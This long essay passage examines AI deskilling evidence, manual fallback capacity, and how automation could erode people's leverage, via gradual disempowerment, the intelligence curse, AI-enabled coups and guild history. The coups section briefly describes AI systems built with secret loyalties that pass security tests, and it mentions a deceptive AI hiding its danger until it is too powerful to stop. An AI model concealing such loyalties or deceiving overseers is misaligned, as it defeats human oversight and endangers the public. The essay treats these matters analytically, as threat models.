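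Something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and nearly double the number of diagnostic procedures. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many growths they find.

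*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which seems hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, the number fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop, which weakens this objection. Doctors still found as many advanced adenomas as before, and these matter most for preventing cancer.

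In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is puzzling because they had found them in 28.4% before they had AI. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse at finding them and the AI made up only part of the loss. The study can't rule out either explanation.

When Sánchez reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning, the Polish study was the only direct evidence of deskilling. A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped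 using it. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they used AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out some deskilling, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether and had months to readjust, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If AI mainly makes doctors look less carefully, they may recover soon after giving it up. That would help a hospital that plans to stop using AI, but if the AI failed suddenly, doctors would have no time to readjust.

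### Pilots and users of AI assistants

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to control the aircraft better than the mental skills needed to fly by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise landing approach by hand. Long experience may therefore be a poor guide to whether a pilot can still fly well without automation.

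Experiments with AI assistants can isolate the effect of AI, but most last only minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave randomly chosen people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. In a similar test of reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

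People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Those with AI had missed some practice, and they may also have become less willing to try after getting instant answers. They had little reason to persist, because correct answers earned them no extra money. Those who mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap.

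*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. In the experiment, 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem, with or without AI, and then answered questions without it. The AI users did no worse on those questions. Participants could earn up to about $18 for doing well, which gave them a reason to keep trying. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the results don't show whether the AI users could have solved a new one alone.

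None of these experiments show what happens to an office that uses AI every day for five years. They suggest that people lose less skill when they keep thinking about the work, so how an office uses AI may matter as much as how often it does.

### When people carried on by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also wiped computers and disabled devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

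Restoring normal control took much longer, and for months staff had to operate some equipment on site because the remote controls still didn't work. They could do this because the substations had manual switches and the companies employed people who knew how to use them. If either had been missing, the blackout would probably have lasted much longer.

In March 2019, hackers disabled thousands of computers around the world belonging to Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. They used ransomware, which locks computer files until the owner pays. The company refused to pay. Workers switched machines to manual control and used paper orders, and some retired employees came back to help because they remembered the older methods.

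Workers could do more by hand in some processes than in others. The smelters kept producing at close to their normal rate. The division that shapes aluminium into products such as window frames ran at about half its usual output in the first days and at 70–80% after a week, though one of its units almost stopped. The attack cost the company about $70 million, much of it from lost production in that division. Manual work reduced the damage, but a company can't keep relying on retired workers, and ten years later there might have been none left to call.

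### What fallback capacity requires

*Regular practice* is the first requirement, and it works best as part of the job. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Gan and Gan describe the stricter American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. All operators also take an operating test every year.

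Airline pilots in the United States must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, but they can meet that requirement while flying very little of each journey by hand. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often pilots did so.

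Practice can also be useful when nothing fails. Around 2014, Toyota set up manual work at about 100 workstations in its Japanese factories. At one plant, workers hammered metal into crankshafts, which machines normally made. Managers wanted workers to understand the process well enough to improve the machines. Toyota reported that the lessons helped cut waste in crankshaft production by 10% and shorten the production line, though other improvements may have contributed. A company is more likely to keep paying for practice that also improves its ordinary work.

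Drills show whether the practice is enough, which managers can't tell from the work people do with AI. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people later did worse without AI than their results with it had suggested. A good drill would switch off the AI without much warning, give staff cases with known answers, and measure how long they take to reach a safe standard. Someone on duty also needs the authority to order a switch to manual work in a real emergency without waiting for a manager.

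Some drills should last for days, because an office might get through one morning by postponing every difficult case but couldn't do that all week. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a study in which knowledge workers went without language models for four days, which exposed gaps in how they worked.

People also need working equipment. Clerks can't assess claims if the only copy of the records is inside the system that failed. The office needs a separate copy, forms that work without the software, and a way to reach claimants.

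Even then, staff may need to work differently during a failure. In Gan and Gan's example, the organization with the best checker could raise its detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5%. A benefits office that did this would send more claims for a second look, which would slow it down further.

Some systems don't need a manual fallback. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Failures that happen too fast for anyone to respond need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable.

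### How many people does 30% take?

Suppose the benefits software handles 1,000 claims a day under the supervision of ten clerks. The office decides that during a failure it must still process 30% of them, or 300 a day, so that the people in most urgent need get their money. A clerk can process 20 claims a day by hand, so the office needs 15 clerks at work who know how to do it.

It needs more than 15 on its staff. If a quarter are on leave, ill or busy dealing with the failure, and a fifth of the rest can't pass a drill, the number is:

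staff needed = (0.3 × 1,000) / (20 × 0.75 × 0.8) = 25

Of the office's ten current clerks, only six would be both available and capable. They could process 120 claims a day, or 12% of the normal load.

Practice would be fairly cheap. If all 25 people spent one day a month processing claims by hand, that would take slightly more time than one full-time job, and they would be doing real work. The main cost is employing 15 more people. The office could reduce that cost by giving them other duties on ordinary days, as long as a failure wouldn't make those duties urgent too.

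Running at 30% also leaves 700 claims a day undone, so the backlog would reach 7,000 after ten working days. If the repaired software could handle 1,200 claims a day, it would need another 35 working days to catch up. The office should decide in advance which claims come first and how long anyone can safely wait.

Clerks who began training after the failure started would be ready too late to help the first claimants. Gan and Gan calculate the reserve an organization needs if it loses 10% of its capability in each period and new training takes four periods to help. The reserve shrinks three times before the training takes effect, so it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times the required level. If the office lost a tenth of its trained people every three months and needed a year to train replacements, it would have to start with 35 people to still have 25 when the first replacements were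 ready.

### Who trains the next experts?

Junior staff learn by doing useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, an employer can stop hiring them and not notice any loss of skill for years, because the experts are still there.

Suppose an engineering firm has 100 experts, 5 of whom retire each year, and a junior takes ten years to become an expert. If the firm stops hiring juniors today, the ones already in training will replace the experts who retire over the next ten years, so the shortage will begin in year 11. If the firm starts hiring again then, it will wait ten years for the first new expert, and by then it will have lost half its experts.

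Employers may also fail to notice that the juniors they do hire are learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data that companies and researchers collect on AI use mostly track how people apply skills they already have, and rarely how they acquire new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use agents for a task from the start may never develop the knowledge needed to take it over.

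*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use AI scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards than those who could not, and did not finish significantly faster. The quiz included finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. People who left the coding entirely to the AI averaged 39%, while those who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

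The prospect of a test without AI may encourage people to keep learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of major contests that ban AI. Perhaps those contests motivated them to learn, or perhaps only people who had learned properly could qualify.

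Simulators can replace some of the lost experience. Trainees can make mistakes in them without hurting anyone, and can practise for emergencies they might never face in their careers. Gan and Gan cite research in which medical students who practised specific skills on simulators did better than those with traditional clinical training. But a simulator can only include faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended using simulators to teach general strategies for solving problems.

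For office work, a simulator could be as simple as a set of old cases with known outcomes. Trainees could learn to assess claims this way, but they wouldn't learn how to talk to a frightened claimant on the phone or notice a new kind of fraud. They could learn those skills from real claims. If the office already audits the software by having people decide a random sample of claims again, juniors could decide these claims first and an experienced clerk could correct their decisions.

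## Human cooperation as a limit on rulers and institutions

People who can do a job by hand can keep it going when a machine fails, and they can also stop it if nobody else can do it. For example, if clerks in a benefits office refuse to process fraud accusations they believe are false, and the office has no other way to process them, the claimants keep getting paid. The clerks have leverage, meaning they have power because withdrawing their work would hurt those who depend on it.

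A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to defend it, and a firm needs staff and customers. Several writers on AI argue that ordinary people owe much of their safety to this dependence, and would lose that protection if machines could do the work instead. Their evidence is mostly historical, because nobody can run an experiment on a whole society.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

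1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If machines do more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
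5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry buys political influence.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, humanity could permanently lose control of its future and might not survive.

People could end up with less say even if AI systems did exactly what each firm or ministry asked.

In the *economy*, people earn money by working, and their spending gives firms a reason to produce what they want. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, households would lose their main income and firms would have less reason to serve them. People could no longer hold back a harmful industry by refusing to work in it, because it could use AI instead.

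People might still live well on dividends or benefits while most economic activity served other purposes. In a worse outcome, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and necessities would become unaffordable even though the economy was rich. People might not be able to see this coming from wages, which in one simplified model rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

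The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight, so even a selfish government has reasons to educate its citizens and avoid enraging them. Its police and soldiers may also refuse particular orders, or let the government fall if it mistreats the people they come from.

*Culture* depends on people to believe and repeat ideas, so an ideology that ruined all its followers would eventually disappear. If AI systems also wrote and spread ideas, a harmful one could persist without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating,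 so the example doesn't show that culture can continue without people.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

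The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and bad government explain much of this poverty. Drago and Laine add that a ruler whose income comes from a mine gains little by building schools. They argue that, similarly, even if parents always want human teachers, a state that no longer taxes graduates' wages has less reason to pay for schools.

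The resource curse has large exceptions. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had autocratic rulers and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work against a government that could use AI surveillance and armed drones to find and crush a revolt early.

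Norway is a more encouraging exception. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians have kept firm control of their government. They had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before they found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

Good institutions can therefore survive when a state needs its people's taxes less. But oil never replaced Norwegian soldiers, judges or tax inspectors, whereas AI might replace people in those jobs. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them.

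### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the narrower argument that anyone who wanted to seize a country illegally has needed other people's help. Soldiers had to occupy the parliament, and officials had to carry out the new ruler's decrees. If enough of them refused, the attempt failed.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. People at an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties that pass every security test. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

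This argument requires fewer assumptions than the gradual disempowerment argument. A country with full employment and fair elections could still be vulnerable if one person commanded an automated army.

Restraint by security forces mattered in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched against East Germany's communist government. Police and troops stood ready at the central station to break up the march, and many people feared a massacre. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, activists had distributed 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence. When the police chief saw the size of the crowd, he suggested a retreat, and the local leaders pulled their forces back. The protests grew over the following weeks, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

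The commanders stopped short of mutiny, since they had no precise orders from Berlin to defy. Egon Krenz, who became the country's leader that month, later claimed that he had told them not to intervene. The Soviet Union also held back. According to a history of the period quoted by IBTimes UK, Mikhail Gorbachev reminded his generals that autumn to keep Soviet troops out of East Germany's conflicts. Even so, the final decision in Leipzig fell to people who could see whom they would be attacking.

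In Seoul, far more people complied. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024. About 1,900 police officers blocked the National Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers entered around midnight, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls to get in, and parliament voted against martial law within hours. Newsday (2025) reports that a year later the Constitutional Court removed the national police chief, saying he had "actively disrupted" parliament's work by sending in officers.

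Even in an established democracy, most police in Seoul obeyed their superiors when they could have refused. But when the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited parliament's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Automated guards under Yoon's command could have covered every wall, without the reluctance that the soldiers and police showed.

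Engineers could try to build machines that refuse illegal orders, and these might be more dependable than the Seoul police. But anyone who could retrain the machines could remove the refusal, so this safeguard works only if no leader can change them alone. Davidson and colleagues also recommend independent checks for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several suppliers.

### Which roles to automate last

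People also restrain institutions in less dramatic ways than refusing to attack a crowd. *Keep humans in the loop* argues that people's concern for one another prevents the worst effects of competition. A manager under pressure to cut costs may keep a safety guard on a machine because she knows the person who uses it. McKernon and Shovelain expect more harm where machines replace such people, or where people stop caring about those they affect. For example, news about a war often focuses on a country's own casualties, so the public may pay less attention to a war fought with robots.

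The resulting advice is to automate solitary work first and the roles that connect many people last. By that rule, a care home should automate the nurse's role last if the nurse is the only link between the residents, their families and the doctors. If an organization automates such a role, McKernon and Shovelain want it to keep a way to reach a human, as when restaurant customers who order on a screen can still find a member of staff.

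Keeping humans in the jobs with the most connections to other people is a sensible way to preserve concern for others, but the number of connections is a poor guide to who can prevent a disaster. An officer in a missile bunker deals with almost nobody, yet that job should be among the last to be automated. Well-connected people can also spread harm. The managers in Australia's Robodebt scheme dealt with many employees and used that position to push debt notices through.

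### Three buttons

A thought experiment can show the difference between having a job and having leverage. A company pays 1,500 people to press buttons. The first 500 press a button that does nothing. The plant stops if the next 500 don't press theirs. The plant can physically run without the last 500 pressing theirs, but the law forbids the company to run it unless they do.

The plant earns $1 million a day before wages, and each group costs $100,000 a day. If the company runs the plant without the legally required presses, it faces a $2 million fine on any day an inspector notices. The table shows what the company loses if one group goes on strike.

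| Group on strike | Lost earnings or expected fines per day | Wages saved per day | Company's net loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button does nothing | $0 | $100,000 | None (it gains $100,000) |
| Plant needs the button | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Law requires the button, inspectors notice 5% of the time | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Law requires the button, inspectors notice 50% of the time | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |

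Workers paid to press a button that does nothing have no leverage over their company, because it would save money if they quit. The company has leverage over them, since it can threaten to end their pay. A government that gave all its citizens make-work to preserve their influence would have the same leverage over them.

The legal requirement gives the workers no power if inspectors are lax. If it is strictly enforced, they have as much power as they would if the plant physically needed them. Such a law can therefore protect people well against a company, but it protects them less against a ruler who controls the inspectors and the courts, and that may be when they need protection most.

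Even workers who must press a button to keep a plant running lose their leverage if the company can easily replace them. Pressing a button takes no skill, so if there are enough unemployed people nearby, the company might replace the strikers within a morning.

The number of people who must cooperate also matters. Suppose the company orders something terrible, and each of these 500 people has an independent 1% chance of refusing. If the plant needs all of them, the chance that everyone complies is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, so the plant almost certainly stops. If it can run with 400, the expected five or so refusals make no difference. Real refusals aren't independent, because seeing one person refuse or be punished affects what others do. But an army that automates enough jobs to operate without the soldiers who refuse has removed most of the protection they provided, even if it still employs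 thousands of others.

### Needed and oppressed

Rulers have often treated people terribly even while depending on them. Drago and Laine, following the historian Ian Morris, point out that almost all farming societies were rigid hierarchies, even though their rulers relied on farmers for food. Slaveholders held enslaved people by force precisely because they depended on their work.

People who are needed have leverage only if they can withhold their cooperation. To strike, workers must be able to talk to one another, survive without pay and stop work without being killed. Modern workers gained much of their influence when they won these freedoms.

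A more modest defence is that dependence limits cruelty. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, said in a 2025 interview with Wiblin. Even this protection can be very weak. Caribbean sugar planters worked enslaved people to death because they could buy others. But people whom the powerful no longer need are also in danger. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because sheep brought in more money.

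These examples support the claim that rulers have more to lose by mistreating people they need, but not the stronger claim that being needed makes people safe. Whether rulers actually suffer that loss depends on how easily they can replace those people or force them to work.

### Shares, votes and loyal machines

Labour may not be people's only source of power. If people owned the AI companies, they would receive the profits. When Wiblin raised this, Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. He fears that humans would become owners who neither run the economy nor understand it, and that those who did run it might stop respecting their property. He admits he has no decisive argument that this would happen. The comparison is also partly reassuring, because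 many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations after losing power.

Voters could protect themselves by making governments share the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues object that if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people then depend on the government for their living while it depends on them for very little. Duvenaud also expects politicians to promise human oversight and then abandon it under competition from other countries. He suggests that governments tolerate disruptive protest today partly because most protesters have to go back to work. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, governments might restrict protest.

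Norway's experience makes the loss of democracy look less inevitable than Duvenaud suggests, at least where institutions are strong before the change. It also suggests that countries should strengthen courts and elections while people can still withhold their labor.

AI systems loyal to individual people could also help. Drago and Laine want each person to control AI that works for them, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests. Such a system could read a complicated bill or organize a boycott for its owner. But the owner would gain leverage only if others suffered when the system stopped working, and a company with a million copies of a better system might not notice that it had stopped. The company that supplies the delegate may also be able to change or disable it.

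Others doubt that the problem is so serious. *Gradual disempowerment*, from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, says advanced AI might help people solve it if they avoid other AI disasters first. It also says that losing control might not be a catastrophe, since people could be happy if benevolent AI ran society well. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about the risk. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, but this is a personal judgement that covers other AI dangers too.

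### Is drudgery a price worth paying?

Keeping people in tedious jobs is a poor way to protect their rights. It wastes their time, makes goods more expensive, and may not even give them power, as when a worker's button does nothing. Rights can also protect people who do no paid work, such as children and pensioners, though the state needs the work of their relatives and fellow citizens.

The argument for human cooperation is much stronger for the few jobs in which machines could help a president seize power, such as making arrests. A country could automate work like copying invoices and still keep people as soldiers, police officers, prosecutors, judges and election officials. Keeping human soldiers would be easier if the country's rivals also agreed to limit autonomous weapons.

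Concentrating the power to refuse in a few jobs creates another danger. Drago and Laine describe how bronze weapons, which were effective but scarce, let a small class of chariot warriors dominate everyone else. Iron was easier to obtain, so rulers could arm much larger armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. If a state needed nobody except ten thousand police officers, it would have to please them but could neglect everyone else. Filling these jobs with people drawn from the whole population for short periods, as countries do for juries and military service, would reduce this risk.

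### Could displaced workers stop AI?

Workers might also use their power to stop the technology that threatens it. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose that people who lose their jobs to AI could create the political pressure for a lasting ban on advanced AI research. They want to prevent AI from destroying humanity, but doubt that warnings about extinction will persuade enough voters. Mass unemployment would affect far more people, and unions already know how to organize them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope workers in many countries would join in demanding an international ban.

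They offer this as an alternative to a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggest allowing AI accidents to happen and using them to win support for a ban. Job losses are harder to explain away than small accidents, which companies can dismiss as faults they have fixed. A huge accident may come too late, and a deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was too powerful to stop.

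The plan depends on sudden job losses. If AI replaces people slowly, many will find other work, governments will calm the rest with small concessions, and some will blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that supporters of a ban might do better in the short run to speed up automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as job protection or a basic income.

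They acknowledge that this would deliberately expose people to harm for an uncertain benefit. They defend it as less objectionable than allowing accidents, because society already lets firms replace workers with machines. But a firm that automates to lower its costs isn't trying to make workers suffer so that they will revolt. Mass unemployment could also bring an authoritarian government to power, raise the risk of war, or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Any of these would make an international ban harder to achieve, or make the world more dangerous if there is no ban.

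Sterri and Skjelbred reject the gentler option of slowing automation from the start. They think few people would support it until they felt threatened. A ban on using AI would also let research continue, so companies might one day release much more powerful systems all at once.

The plan, which was published in a journal, would require some campaigners to speed up automation while others organized the people automation harmed. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that it might be self-defeating if the public found out.

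Dangerous AI might also arrive before AI causes unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will keep paying for research only if companies sell useful products along the way, so job losses should come first. Their reply is plausible for ordinary products, but a company can use its strongest models for its own research long before it sells them.

Unions might also accept a deal instead of a ban. American railroads ended most firemen's jobs by protecting the people who already held them. An AI company or a government could similarly offer workers secure incomes, and the workers might then let the research continue. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labour movements would allow research on making AI safe while blocking research on making it more powerful, but a union has no obvious reason to care about that distinction if both kinds of research threaten jobs.

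The plan's biggest weakness is its timing. People who have already lost their jobs can still vote, march or break machines to force a bargain, as the Luddites did, but they can't strike. Workers would have the most leverage while they expected AI to replace them but their employers still needed them. Electricians who connect data centres to the grid, for example, could delay AI development by refusing to do that work. A movement that waited for mass unemployment to persuade people would gain supporters, but it would have less power because many of them would no longer have work to withhold.

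## Guilds and Luddites: refusing machines to keep control of a trade

For centuries, European craftsmen petitioned, went on strike and rioted to keep certain machines out of their trades. They mainly wanted control over their pay and terms of work, so the safety they were protecting was their own economic security. Their history shows how long a group can keep work for people while others automate, and who loses as a result.

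### What guilds kept out

A craft guild was a local association of people in the same trade, such as weaving or nail-making. The town or the ruler gave its members the sole right to do that work in the area. To join, a man usually had to serve as an apprentice, work for a master for some years and then pay a fee. Guilds spread across Europe from about 1100, and in many countries they kept their power until the French Revolution or later.

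Most townspeople did not belong to a guild. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) puts guild masters at 50–60% of householders in sixteenth-century London or Augsburg, but at most 20% in Paris, Florence or Turin. Few guilds admitted women, except for masters' widows, and most kept out Jews, migrants, labourers and anyone who couldn't afford the fee.

The historian S. R. Epstein found that guilds generally accepted inventions that saved capital or raised skill but almost always fought those that saved labour, as Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018) report in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*. A furnace that burned less fuel left a smith with as much work as before, but a loom that did the work of several weavers threatened their living.

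The ribbon loom wove many ribbons side by side, while an ordinary loom wove one at a time. In 1604 the guilds of Leiden, in the Netherlands, asked the city to ban it. The city refused because it feared that ribbon-making would move to nearby Delft, where the guilds were weaker. Around Basel, merchants placed the looms in villages, beyond the reach of the city's guilds.

Elsewhere, guilds got the loom banned, but a ban could not protect ribbon weavers if shops could sell cheap Dutch ribbons. Most European states therefore also blocked imports of these ribbons, according to Ogilvie. This kept the weavers in work, but everyone who bought ribbons paid more.

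### Did guilds protect skill or income?

Epstein argued that guilds solved a problem with training. A master fed and taught an apprentice for years, and the apprentice repaid him by working for low wages once he had some skill. An apprentice who left early could sell that skill to somebody else. Guilds made it harder to leave early, so masters could teach without losing money. Other historians add that journeymen carried new techniques from town to town, and that guild inspections reassured customers who couldn't judge cloth themselves.

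Ogilvie replies in *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?* that this case relies too much on guild laws, which show what guilds promised but not what they did. Detailed local studies, including Ogilvie's own work on the German territory of Württemberg, show guilds overcharging customers, underpaying suppliers and shutting out competitors. Many successful crafts managed without apprenticeships. In Ogilvie's view, guilds lasted because they shared their profits with rulers, who enforced their privileges in return. Epstein objected that Ogilvie's evidence on training came from a single industry, worsted cloth.

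A guild could use the same rule to train apprentices and exclude rivals, but what courts punished offers some evidence of its purpose. In 1669 a German town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave. If the guild had cared only about quality, it could have inspected the cloth. In 1662 a court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild, although a quality rule should protect customers like them. A few cases can't settle the dispute, but these fines are hard to explain except as a way to protect guild members' income.

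### When blocking a machine stops working

Desmet and colleagues built a mathematical model of when craftsmen can keep a machine out. It has two towns, each with many industries. At first every firm uses skilled craftsmen. A firm can switch to machines, which produce more per worker and need only unskilled labour, but it must pay a large fixed cost to install them. The craftsmen in an industry can stop every firm in their own town from switching, but not firms in the other town.

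The model goes through three stages:

1. Firms are too small to recover the fixed cost, so nobody wants the machines and nobody needs to block them.
2. A firm could now profit by switching, but the industry's total profit would be too small to make up for the wages its craftsmen would lose. They form a guild and block the machines.
3. The profit is large enough to compensate every craftsman, so the blocking ends.

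The third stage begins when

V × Π / G + wᵤ > wₛ

V is the number of firms in the town's industry, Π is the profit each would make with machines, and G is the number of guild members. The wages of unskilled and skilled workers are wᵤ and wₛ. A craftsman stops resisting when his share of the profits plus an unskilled worker's wage exceeds his old wage.

Suppose a town's cloth industry sells £1,000 of cloth a year and pays 100 craftsmen £10 each. Unskilled workers earn £7.50. With machines, the industry employs 120 unskilled people, including those who install and maintain the machines, for a total of £900. On the same sales, that leaves a profit of £100, or £1 for each craftsman if they share it equally. A craftsman who also took an unskilled job would earn £8.50 in total, which is less than £10, so the craftsmen block the machines.

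If the town doesn't trade with its neighbour, growth doesn't make it easier to compensate the craftsmen. In the model, people spend a fixed share of their income on cloth, so when cloth gets cheaper, they buy more of it but spend the same amount in total. That money used to go entirely to the craftsmen. Now it has to pay a larger workforce, so the industry can't leave every craftsman as well off as before. A town twice the size would have twice the sales, but also twice as many craftsmen to compensate.

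Trade changes this, because cheap cloth can win customers from the other town. If it brings in another £500 of sales and the industry needs 150 workers, wages come to £1,125 and the profit is £375. Each craftsman could then receive £3.75 of the profit on top of a £7.50 wage, for a total of £11.25, and would gain by allowing the machines.

### What the evidence says about competition between towns

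Desmet and colleagues measured how easily English towns of at least 5,000 people could reach one another's customers. One measure counts the people in other towns within 20 km, since a 40 km round trip was about the most anyone could travel in a day. Another is the average distance at which a town could reach as many outside customers as it had residents.

| Year | Average population of a town | People in other towns within 20 km | Distance to reach as many outside customers as residents |
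|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 11,200 | 0 | 93 km |
| 1600 | 19,100 | 0 | 70 km |
| 1700 | 25,100 | 1,300 | 44 km |
| 1750 | 28,000 | 5,200 | 44 km |
| 1800 | 21,200 | 73,800 | 21 km |
| 1850 | 50,800 | 190,600 | 21 km |

Between 1750 and 1800, the average size of English towns fell, probably because many small towns had just passed 5,000 people. Competition still rose sharply, as England had more and more towns that could take one another's trade.

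Patent records give the theory some support. In 38 English counties around 1700, 1750 and 1800, inventors took out more patents where towns faced more competition from other towns. After controlling for competition, a larger total market, including the town's own residents, did not go with more patents. But a patent shows where a machine was invented, which may not be where it was used. Thriving industries may also have attracted both inventors and new towns.

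To test the timing, Desmet and colleagues set the model's parameters so that guilds began blocking machines in 1600, then added the later growth of English towns. In the model, blocking ends in about 1822. If towns had stayed as far apart as in 1400, blocking would have ended when the average town reached about 65,000 people, instead of about 32,000.

The date fits well with the abolition of English guild privileges in 1835, but less well with other facts. Factories were spinning cotton by the 1770s. Ogilvie reports that only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600, when guilds in the model start to block machines.

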